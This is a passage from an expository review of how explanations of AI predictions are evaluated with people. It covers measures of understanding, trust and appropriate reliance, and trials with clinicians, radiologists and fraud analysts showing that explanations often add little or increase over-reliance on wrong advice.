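Hase and Bansal attribute the entire gain in accuracy between steps 2 and 4 to the explanations, but users also had extra practice, and no group went through both rounds without explanations. The number of training examples can also affect scores. Users can't see a pattern with too few, but some users in this study found it hard to remember what they had learned from only 16, so a low score may reflect poor memory.

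The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points across both kinds of simulation, from a baseline of about 71%. It added only 1 point on film reviews, which another model classified as positive or negative. Prototype explanations, which show a similar earlier case, raised accuracy by nearly 10 points in counterfactual simulation. Accuracy fell by 3 points with them in forward simulation, but that change is small enough to be noise. Three other methods had no clear effect. The margins of error were around 10 points, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

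*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) points out that explanations have little room to improve people's predictions of a model when those predictions are already accurate without them. A small gain therefore does not necessarily mean that the explanations are poor.

### Feeling and performance

Hase and Bansal also asked users to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the output. They found no evidence that the ratings predicted users' success. On film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with anything from a fall in accuracy of 3 percentage points to a rise of 5. Explanations that combined four methods were among the best rated, but on the income data they raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

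Psychologists had seen something similar long before. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil described the "illusion of explanatory depth": people think they understand how things like tides work until they have to explain them, and then they lower their estimates. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion among people using SHAP. Participants played the part of private lenders and explored a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. A moderator guided 40 of them by video call, and another 107 worked online by themselves. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several stages:

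| Stage | Online | Moderated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | Not asked |
| After exploring SHAP explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After describing the model in writing | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After eight test questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

Writing a description made the moderated group less confident but had little effect on the online group, which spent less time on it. The online group kept most of its confidence until people saw their results, and then it fell below its level before they saw any explanations.

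Guessing would have produced an average of 1.86 correct answers out of eight. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, or only 16% and 13% after correcting for guessing. The test was demanding because most questions required choosing the correct risk range from five, and participants were typically about one range off. Everyone had seen explanations before taking the test, so the study can't show whether SHAP improved actual understanding. It does show that people overestimated what they had learned about the model in general from explanations of individual loans.

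A stricter check is to give some people an explanation with no useful content. Psychologists call this a placebic explanation and have studied its use between people since the 1970s. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested such explanations by asking 189 Americans to choose the best age for fictional people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. After each of ten practice scenarios, everyone saw the correct answer. One group of 63 got nothing else. A second group also got a placebic explanation, such as that claiming at 70 would pay this person the most in the long run. A third got what the researchers call an actionable explanation, such as that someone with a long life ahead should claim later because the monthly payments will be larger. All three groups then did ten new scenarios without explanations.

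| Group | Average error in the test (years) |
| --- | --- |
| No explanations | 2.87 |
| Placebic explanations | 3.05 |
| Actionable explanations | 2.52 |

Participants who got actionable explanations did significantly better than those who got placebic ones. They also did better than those who got no explanations, but the difference was not quite significant on this measure, while it was significant for the bonuses that participants earned for accuracy. Yet participants who got placebic explanations were as satisfied with the AI agent as those who got actionable ones.

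This is good evidence against using satisfaction as a measure of understanding, but weaker evidence against asking people directly about their understanding. Two of the three satisfaction items asked whether people enjoyed the agent or working with it. Three other items asked whether the explanations had helped, and the actionable group gave somewhat higher ratings on these, though the difference could have been due to chance. People who gave higher ratings on these items also tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32). That correlation may overstate how well the ratings measure understanding, because participants saw their errors during the test and filled in the survey afterwards.

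### Understanding as a set of abilities

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose defining understanding by what a person can do. They name six groups of abilities, listed here from roughly the least to the most demanding, with examples adapted to the admission model:

| Ability | What the person could do |
| --- | --- |
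| Recognizing | Say what an output of 0.85 stands for |
| Assessing | Pick out flags that look unreasonable |
| Predicting | Say whether the model will flag a new patient |
| Intervening | Change an input, or the model, to get a desired result |
| Explaining | Describe what led to a flag |
| Designing | Specify the parts of such a model and how they work together |

Explaining and intervening are on the same level. The order isn't strict, because an engineer may know how the model produced a flag but lack the medical knowledge to assess it. Earlier studies had tested most of these abilities, although Speith and colleagues knew of no experiment that tested designing. They would not use self-reports to measure understanding, since these can't show whether people understand or only feel that they do.

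One objection is that people can pass a test without understanding, by making lucky guesses or repeating a memorised explanation. Speith and colleagues reply that this calls for better tests, such as asking people to explain in different words or make predictions about many altered cases. Conversely, a nurse may understand the model but be unable to put it into words. Speith and colleagues accept that abilities may not capture everything philosophers mean by understanding. They claim only that the definition is useful, which seems fair because evaluators need something they can observe.

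In practice, testing one ability does not show whether a person has the others. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were not better at predicting it, and another in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited and sometimes incorrect understanding of it. They recommend using more than one test.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan would skip measuring understanding and check directly for whatever it is meant to achieve, such as fairness. But when the goal is for a particular person to be able to check something, the evaluator has to test that person. In an example from Speith and colleagues, a company uses AI to rank job applicants. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination needs to assess one decision. If she wants to do better next time, she needs to know what to change in her application. An auditor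 has to assess the system's decisions overall and predict whether they will stay fair, while a developer who finds a bias must be able to remove it.

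## Measuring whether people trust the system when they should

A nurse can understand the admission model well and still follow it too often or too rarely. Evaluators test whether an explanation helps with this by asking people how much they trust the system, observing whether they follow its advice, or both.

### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Trustworthiness is a quality of the explanation, while trust and reliance concern the user. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and note that people can have one without the other. A bank customer may distrust an adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option. A nurse who generally trusts the admission model may overrule it for one patient.

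| Term | What it describes | How evaluators measure it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trustworthiness | The explanation | Computed tests, mainly of fidelity and stability |
| Trust | The user's attitude | Questionnaires and interviews |
| Reliance | The user's behaviour | Whether the user follows the AI's advice |
| Appropriate reliance | The user's behaviour, given who was right | Whether the user follows right advice and overrules wrong advice |

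An explanation's fidelity doesn't depend on whether anyone has seen it, so it doesn't measure trust. Researchers often conflate the two. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026), for example, groups fidelity with measures of trust.

A higher trust score is an improvement only if people trusted the system too little before. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) point out in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* that someone who trusts a model completely will accept all its mistakes. A more confident tone could also raise the score without any change to the model.

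### Trust questionnaires

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. In many of them, participants also answered questions about their attitudes, and five used a questionnaire called Trust in Automation. Raees and Papangelis argue that these answers can't show whether reliance is appropriate, partly because people may report high trust in a system that simply agrees with them.

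Stated trust partly predicts behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they would rely on the AI were more likely to follow its recommendations, but the correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation between people. Those who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance on the AI, so an interface that encouraged people to check the evidence might lower the reliance they report.

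In *Painting the Black Box White*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) questioned 44 cardiology residents and specialists who had read heart traces with AI support. Trust, the perceived quality of explanations and the tendency to defer to the AI were correlated. Good explanations may have led participants to defer to the AI, but participants who already trusted it may also have rated its explanations more highly.

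### Switching, delegating and betting

Most behavioural tests ask for two decisions. The participant decides alone, sees the AI's advice, and then decides again. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formula for the most common summary:

switch fraction = decisions switched to agree with the AI ÷ decisions on which the user and the AI first disagreed

When the answers are numbers, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves towards the AI's answer as a fraction of the gap between their first answer and the AI's. If a doctor first puts the probability of admission at 40%, the AI says 80%, and the doctor moves to 60%, the weight is 0.5. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that the weight of advice and the switch fraction both measure how much people rely on AI, and that measuring appropriate reliance is harder.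 A switch fraction of 1 would be ideal if the AI were always right, but if the AI were wrong whenever it disagreed with the user, every switch would be a mistake.

Another test is whether people will delegate a task to the AI. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) recommends a version in which participants first get to know the system, then see a new task and choose whether to do it themselves or leave it to the AI. They choose without seeing the AI's answer or explanation, so they can't pick the AI just because they like its answer. However, the test can't show whether an explanation would have helped them catch a particular mistake.

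Betting tasks pay people according to the probabilities they report. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, used a close relative of a bet with 257 medical students, who gave probabilities for possible diagnoses before and after seeing AI advice. Payment followed a quadratic scoring rule. A simple version for two diagnoses is

payment = 1 − (1 − p)²

where p is the probability that the student gave to the correct diagnosis. A student who is 70% sure can expect 0.79 by saying so, but only 0.70 by claiming certainty, so honesty pays best. The method also picks up changes of mind that are too small to change the diagnosis. If a student moves from 50% to 80% after the AI recommends a diagnosis, a standard probability calculation implies that the student treated the AI as 80% accurate.

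### The trust coefficient

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, proposed a single number for trust. It uses mutual information, a measure of how much one set of answers reveals about another:

information transfer rate = mutual information ÷ average time per decision

trust coefficient = rate between the user's decisions and the model's outputs ÷ rate between the user's decisions and the correct answers

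A coefficient above 1 means the user's decisions match the model more closely than they match the truth, which Schmidt and Biessmann interpret as too much trust. They asked crowd workers to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Some workers saw three highlighted words in each review, chosen by LIME or by COVAR, a simpler method based on how words vary with the model's outputs.

| Highlights | Workers' accuracy | Seconds per review | Trust coefficient |
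| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.0% | 8.9 | 0.713 |
| LIME | 81.7% | 7.2 | 0.961 |
| COVAR | 84.5% | 6.7 | 1.215 |

By this measure, workers with COVAR highlights trusted the model too much, yet they were the fastest and most accurate group. They never saw the model's outputs and did not know that a model was involved, so the result is hard to call trust. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* argues that the coefficient measures agreement rather than reliance. A worker who misreads the same sarcastic reviews as the model will get a high coefficient even if the model did not influence them.

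The coefficient doesn't capture how long people take to decide, though Schmidt and Biessmann say it does. Both rates divide by the same average time, so time cancels out.

### Two ratios of appropriate reliance

A common way to measure appropriate reliance is to count how often people end up agreeing with right advice and disagreeing with wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues object that this gives the AI credit for decisions that people would have made anyway. They therefore record a first decision and keep only the cases in which the user and the AI disagreed and one of them was right:

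relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases in which only the AI was right

relative self-reliance = refusals to switch ÷ cases in which only the user was right

Both ratios should be high. The second measures resistance to AI error.

Studies count reliance in different ways. Suppose a nurse wrongly expects a patient to go home, the AI makes the same prediction, and the nurse sticks with it. Raees and Papangelis explain that under the traditional approach this counts as over-reliance, even though the AI didn't change the nurse's answer, while Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out. Of the 22 experiments, ten used the traditional approach, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used a third, based on whether the AI's influence on the user was beneficial or harmful.

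Evaluators need both ratios, as an invented example shows. Users and the AI disagree on 60 cases, and the AI is right in 40 and the users in 20. Accepting a wrong AI answer loses 3 points, and rejecting a right one loses 1.

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched when only the AI was right | 30 of 40 (0.75) | 36 of 40 (0.90) |
| Held out when only the user was right | 8 of 20 (0.40) | 5 of 20 (0.25) |
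| Switch fraction | 42 of 60 (0.70) | 51 of 60 (0.85) |
| Correct decisions | 38 | 41 |
| Right AI answers rejected | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong AI answers accepted | 12 | 15 |
| Total cost | 10 + (3 × 12) = 46 | 4 + (3 × 15) = 49 |

The explanation increases the number of correct decisions but also the total harm from errors. It makes users 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the AI's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong, so they are more compliant but no better at spotting errors. Correct decisions rise only because the AI was right in most of the disagreements. If it had been right in half of them, the number of correct decisions would not have changed. The explanation is worth having only if accepting a wrong answer does less than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one.

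### Bad decisions and bad luck

Both ratios depend on whether the AI turned out to be right, which users can't know when they decide. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of its disagreements with a nurse, and nothing distinguishes those cases from the other 10%. The nurse should follow it every time, but would then score 0 for resistance to AI error. Schemmer and colleagues accept that if the AI's errors are random, people should follow whichever is better on average, themselves or the AI. They designed their ratios for AI systems whose errors people could learn to recognize.

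Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition, which counts accepting wrong advice as over-reliance, leads to contradictions. When people with AI help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on the AI too little. Yet in several such experiments, most of the lost accuracy came from people accepting wrong advice.

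Guo and colleagues instead compare users with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always chooses whichever answer is more likely to pay off. They divide the users' shortfall into two parts:

- **Reliance loss** comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall.
- **Discrimination loss** comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Separating reliance loss from discrimination loss helps in choosing a remedy. Telling people how accurate the AI is may reduce reliance loss, while reducing discrimination loss may require clearer information about each case or stronger reasons to study it.

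They also set a minimum standard, which is the better result of always following the AI and never following it. In the invented example, users who never followed the AI would lose 40 points, because they would reject 40 right answers and accept no wrong ones. Both groups did worse, losing 46 and 49 points. Comparing only these two scores would not show that, with these penalties, users would be better off without the AI.

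### Persuasive explanations of wrong advice

Explanations can leave decisions no better, or make them worse, because a convincing explanation also makes wrong advice more convincing. This is called the "white box paradox" because explanations are supposed to make an opaque "black box" model more like a white box. Convincing explanations can also add to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information.

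In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, medical students each assessed 15 real cases with advice from GPT-4, which was right 73.4% of the time. Explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Students with explanations treated right advice as if it came from an AI with 88% accuracy, and wrong advice as if it came from one with 79%. They gave wrong advice less weight than right advice, but gave both more weight than the AI's actual accuracy justified. Wrong advice did the most harm to students who were least sure of their own diagnosis.

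Khanna and colleagues put the average benefit at 3.2 percentage points, but correct advice alone contributes roughly that much (73.4% of 4.3). Subtracting the harm from wrong advice leaves about 1.9 points.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma from harmless moles in photographs. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI classified ten of them correctly. The table gives the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, when they saw the AI's advice.

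| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. GPT-4V, an older language model that could read images, generated the written explanations. It rarely invented skin features, but it often described ambiguous ones as if they clearly fitted the prediction. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

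Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph. Wrong AI predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, and the researchers concluded that they were resilient. But the physicians had little accuracy to lose, because without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Each saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, so at that rate the whole group would have diagnosed only about 44 of those cases correctly without AI.

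Medical students deferred more than the physicians on the same task, which is better evidence that expertise helps. Even physicians may be vulnerable if they see the AI's written explanation before making their own diagnosis. The share who deferred completely was 19 percentage points higher in that case, but this figure is very uncertain because each group had only about 19 physicians.

Other experiments have found smaller or different effects. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports a similar result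 from Schemmer and colleagues' 200-person experiment, in which explanations affected how often people switched to correct AI advice but had no significant effect on how often they resisted wrong advice.

Schemmer and colleagues also list five earlier studies of feature attributions for individual cases. Two found that the attributions improved appropriate reliance, two found that they worsened it, and one found no effect. The studies used different measures, which may explain some of the disagreement.

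The choice of participants may matter even more. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four gave domain experts tasks suited to their work, while many of the others paid crowd workers to do tasks they had no stake in. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. But professionals can also rely too much on AI. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested 85 healthcare practitioners on chest X-rays and found that written explanations led to significant over-reliance, and that adding heatmaps reduced it.

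Reducing over-reliance is also not enough. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a test of three interventions for language model users. All three reduced over-reliance in some settings but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. This is the reverse of the invented example, because people reject more advice whether it is right or wrong. The same review describes an experiment with more promising results, in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or noticed inconsistencies in the explanation, both of which gave them something to check.

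### What clinicians' trust depends on

Researchers have often studied whether explanations increase clinicians' trust in AI. In a doctoral thesis, Rosenbacke (2025) reports a systematic review which found that clinicians trusted AI more when it came with explanations. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) describes more mixed findings from a review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, in which clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations could increase trust, but confusing or demanding ones could reduce it or make no difference. Neither summary shows whether the clinicians trusted the AI in the right cases.

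Kelly and colleagues interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic as they used a model that suggests treatments based on patients' questionnaires. Feature attributions helped build trust because they resembled clinical reasoning. The psychologists were therefore responding to how plausible the explanations seemed, not to how accurately they described the model.

The psychologists were careful in other ways. They would trust the model for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview, if it had safeguards like flagging suicide risk. They also wanted ongoing evidence of its performance. A single trust score would leave out these conditions, which largely determine whether trust is appropriate.

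### Appropriate trust as the main outcome

Löfström and colleagues propose using appropriate trust to compare explanation methods. In 15 surveys of the field, they found many criteria that depend on users' feelings, such as satisfaction, and are hard to compare across studies. They suggest measuring what those feelings lead to, which is whether users can tell right predictions from wrong ones and act accordingly. Researchers could then compare a heatmap and a counterfactual on the same scale.

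Löfström and colleagues define appropriate trust largely by what people do, which makes it close to appropriate reliance and much easier to observe than an attitude. This helps answer the objection, found in many of the surveys, that trust is subjective and hard to measure. However, they found no accepted threshold for appropriate trust, so an evaluator could show that one method beats another without knowing whether either is good enough.

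Reliance is hard to measure. In 20 of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made a decision before seeing the AI's advice. A triage nurse who sees the flag on opening a patient's record doesn't make that first decision, and may defer to the AI more as a result. An accurate AI also makes few errors, which leaves few chances to observe whether people reject wrong advice. The lay people in Xu and colleagues' study saw only two wrong predictions each, so a person's score for resisting AI error could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Researchers can include more errors, but people may become warier of an AI that is often wrong.

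Appropriate reliance also doesn't prove that an explanation is true, as Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation example shows. For a nurse deciding whether to follow a flag, it is still a better main outcome than stated trust, as long as the evaluator reports both ratios and the harm from each kind of error. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to know what the model relied on, so fidelity should be the main outcome.

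## Measuring whether explanations improve decisions

Appropriate reliance should lead to better decisions, and evaluators can measure those decisions directly, but few do. *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Hettikankanamage, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 journal articles on explained predictions, none of which included a structured test with human users.

### The four arms

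To find out what an explanation contributes, an experiment needs four arms, or conditions under which someone or something makes the decision. For the admission model they would be:

| Arm | Why the experiment needs it |
| --- | --- |
| Doctor alone | Shows how good the decisions are without AI |
| AI alone | Shows whether involving the doctor improves on the AI |
| Doctor with the AI's output | Compared with the doctor alone, shows the effect of the output |
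| Doctor with the output and an explanation | Compared with the output alone, shows the effect of the explanation |

The effect of an explanation is the difference between how well people decide with the AI's prediction alone and how well they decide with both the prediction and the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The prediction therefore accounted for 5.2 percentage points of the improvement, and the further 0.8 points with the heatmap were not statistically significant. Without the prediction-only condition, the full 6.0 points would have seemed to come from explainable AI.

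In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) found that an influential earlier study had not tested predictions without explanations. In that study, five anaesthetists tried to foresee dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery, and they did better with both predictions and SHAP explanations than with neither.

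The two arms must also show the same outputs, or the benefit of better outputs may be mistaken for a benefit of the explanations. Some researchers add a fifth arm with meaningless explanations, to check that any benefit comes from the content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* created such explanations by shuffling the links between features and contributions, and experts checked that none of the results were plausible by chance. Clinicians then chose insulin doses without knowing that the explanations were faulty.

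### Errors, costs and time

Accuracy counts every error equally, which rarely matches what errors cost. Amarasinghe and colleagues worked with an online shop where analysts check suspicious orders for fraud. They scored the analysts by

percent dollar regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions ÷ revenue that perfect decisions would bring in

They assumed that blocking a legitimate $100 order costs $80 on average, because half of blocked customers abandon the purchase and one in ten takes $300 of future business elsewhere. Letting through a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, which includes card fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. A correct approval is worth $400, counting the customer's future business.

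Time is also a cost. If an explanation adds 15 seconds to every decision and changes none of them, the shop is worse off.

The choice of participants matters because experts may already know what an explanation contains, while novices may have more to learn from it but also be easier to mislead. An easier task also cannot replace the real one. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at forward simulation did not predict whether explanations helped people with a real task.

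The choice of cases can also change the result. An explanation can't improve decisions that people already get right, so researchers often pick hard cases or change the mix of cases. This makes effects easier to detect, but participants may behave differently if, for example, fraud is much more common in the study than in their work.

### What an explanation is worth

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman value explanations by the payoff from the decisions they lead to:

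value of explanation = average payoff with output and explanation − average payoff with output alone

To use this formula, an evaluator has to list the possible facts, the possible actions and the payoff for each combination. In the paper's example, a doctor is deciding whether to order a biopsy. The payoff is 1 if the biopsy finds disease, 0 if it shows the patient is healthy, and a value in between, such as 0.5, if the doctor doesn't order one.

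In an invented example, half the patients have symptoms that put their risk at 70%, and the other half have a risk of 10%. A doctor who ignored the symptoms would do best by ordering no biopsies, for an average payoff of 0.5. An ideal doctor would order biopsies only for the high-risk half and average (0.7 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.6. No explanation based on those symptoms could raise anyone's average above 0.6. If real doctors average 0.55 with the AI's output alone and 0.57 when they also see an explanation, the explanation raises their average by 0.02, out of a possible 0.05.

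The ideal doctor gains nothing from an explanation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that this holds for any decision and any explanation that software calculates from the model's inputs and output. Call the inputs x, the output y and the explanation z. Anyone who has x and y, and knows how the explanation method works, can calculate z. Therefore

probability of disease given x, y and z = probability of disease given x and y

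If the probabilities are the same, the best action and its expected payoff are the same too. The AI's output is also redundant, because the model calculates it from x.

This ideal reasoner sees every input and knows exactly how inputs, outputs and outcomes are related. No real doctor does, so explanations can help real users only where those users fall short of this ideal. A nurse looking at 23 triage readings may miss the important one, and a chart that highlights it saves effort. Some people also judge the odds correctly but then choose badly. An explanation that contains little information about the patient can still help if it suggests that the model is unreliable in this case and that the doctor should give more weight to what only they can see.

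Researchers should therefore find out what people get wrong before designing an explanation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman re-analysed two older experiments to show why. In one, people were not very good at spotting fake hotel reviews without help. Heatmaps over the words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points and similar examples raised it by 8, but heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7. Much of the benefit may therefore have had little to do with what the heatmaps showed about the model. In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The explanations added little to what people had already worked out, and their effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1.

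### Fraud analysts

Two experiments at the online shop show how much the design matters. In the first, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (*How can I choose an explainer?*, 2021) asked three professional fraud analysts to approve or decline real past orders that were hard for the shop's model to classify. The analysts judged 200 orders from the order details alone, 200 with the model's risk score, and then 300 with each of three kinds of feature attribution. The researchers chose the orders so that half were fraudulent.

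In the second, Amarasinghe and colleagues recruited the same analysts but kept the real fraud rate for such orders, 15%. Analysts could also pass an order to a senior colleague, as they do at work, and the researchers counted ten minutes for each order passed on. Each arm had 500 orders. Two arms had meaningless explanations. One showed features picked at random, and the other showed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on the order's timestamp.

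| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per order, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per order, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| With risk score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
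| With score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With score and random features | Not tested | Not tested | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With score and irrelevant features | Not tested | Not tested | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In 2021, the score made the analysts faster but much less accurate. Explanations seemed to restore over half of the lost accuracy, but this gain was not statistically significant, and the analysts were still most accurate with no AI. In 2022, the score made them both faster and more accurate. Adding explanations slowed them down without significantly improving any measure, and the meaningless explanations did about as well as the real ones.

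The 2022 figures also show why accuracy is a poor measure of decision quality. With fraud at 15%, someone who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any arm. But if fraudulent and legitimate orders were worth the same on average, that person would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, more than the analysts lost in any arm.

The analysts felt that explanations helped. They said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% with LIME explanations. But they passed on about as many orders to senior colleagues as before, and their decisions were no better.

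Neither experiment proves that explanations had no effect. Only three analysts took part, and they went through the conditions in stages, so practice may have affected the comparisons. In the 2022 experiment, the analysts caught 49% of the frauds with the score alone and 38% when they also saw SHAP explanations, but each arm contained only about 75 frauds, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

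### Clinicians and a biased model

Explanations might be most valuable when the AI is badly wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial published in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw predictions from a standard model and from models the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations.

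Their accuracy without AI was 73%. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and explanations recovered only about 2 of them. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations made the fault obvious by showing that a model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour, one of the researchers, expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the predictions, but they mostly didn't. An accurate explanation can therefore reveal the fault that matters without protecting the patient. The trial was an online survey, though, and clinicians who used a model every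 day might learn to recognize its faults.

### Newer trials

In recent trials, explanations sometimes improved decisions but more often added little to the AI's output. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews 13 medical studies that measured performance with explanations. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that people did worse with explanations than with unexplained AI.

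*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more favourable trials. The trial randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

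Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 14.2 points. Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses did slightly worse than the diagnosis-only group. They often accepted the first suggestion when it was wrong, possibly because a list of five seems complete and discourages people from considering others.

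Some of the benefit of showing the AI's reasoning may have come from more accurate answers. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its share of correct diagnoses from 75% to 80%. The reasoning group still did better after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this analysis excludes the cases in which AI support made the most difference.

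They also suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the AI's errors. Their figures give little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time when shown the reasoning and between 25% and 31% when shown only the diagnosis. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group, so the radiologists would have done better on average by always following it.

Results also vary with the task. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that lay people interpreting radiology reports decided more accurately when given explanations. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants who diagnosed genetic conditions from photographs of faces found the AI support useful, especially when it matched their own reasoning, but it had little effect on their diagnoses. *Supporting Calibrated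 Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that explanations written by language models worked best for logical reasoning in words, while no form of support was best for every task. This fits the payoff account, because readers can check an argument step by step but have to do most of the interpreting themselves when shown a heatmap on a face.

Even when explanations help, another way of using the AI may lead to better decisions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examined 16 sets of results in which 1,423 people received explained advice. It compared them with a scheme in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and, when they disagree, a second person decides. The scheme was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons and less accurate in three. For expert dermatologists, explained advice was no better than advice without explanations, but the scheme raised accuracy by 3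 percentage points. The scheme needs a second person for some cases, so an evaluator should also take that extra work into account.

### Meta-analyses of people working with AI

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) conducted the largest one on this subject in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. They express each result as an effect size, the difference in average performance divided by how much performance typically varies.

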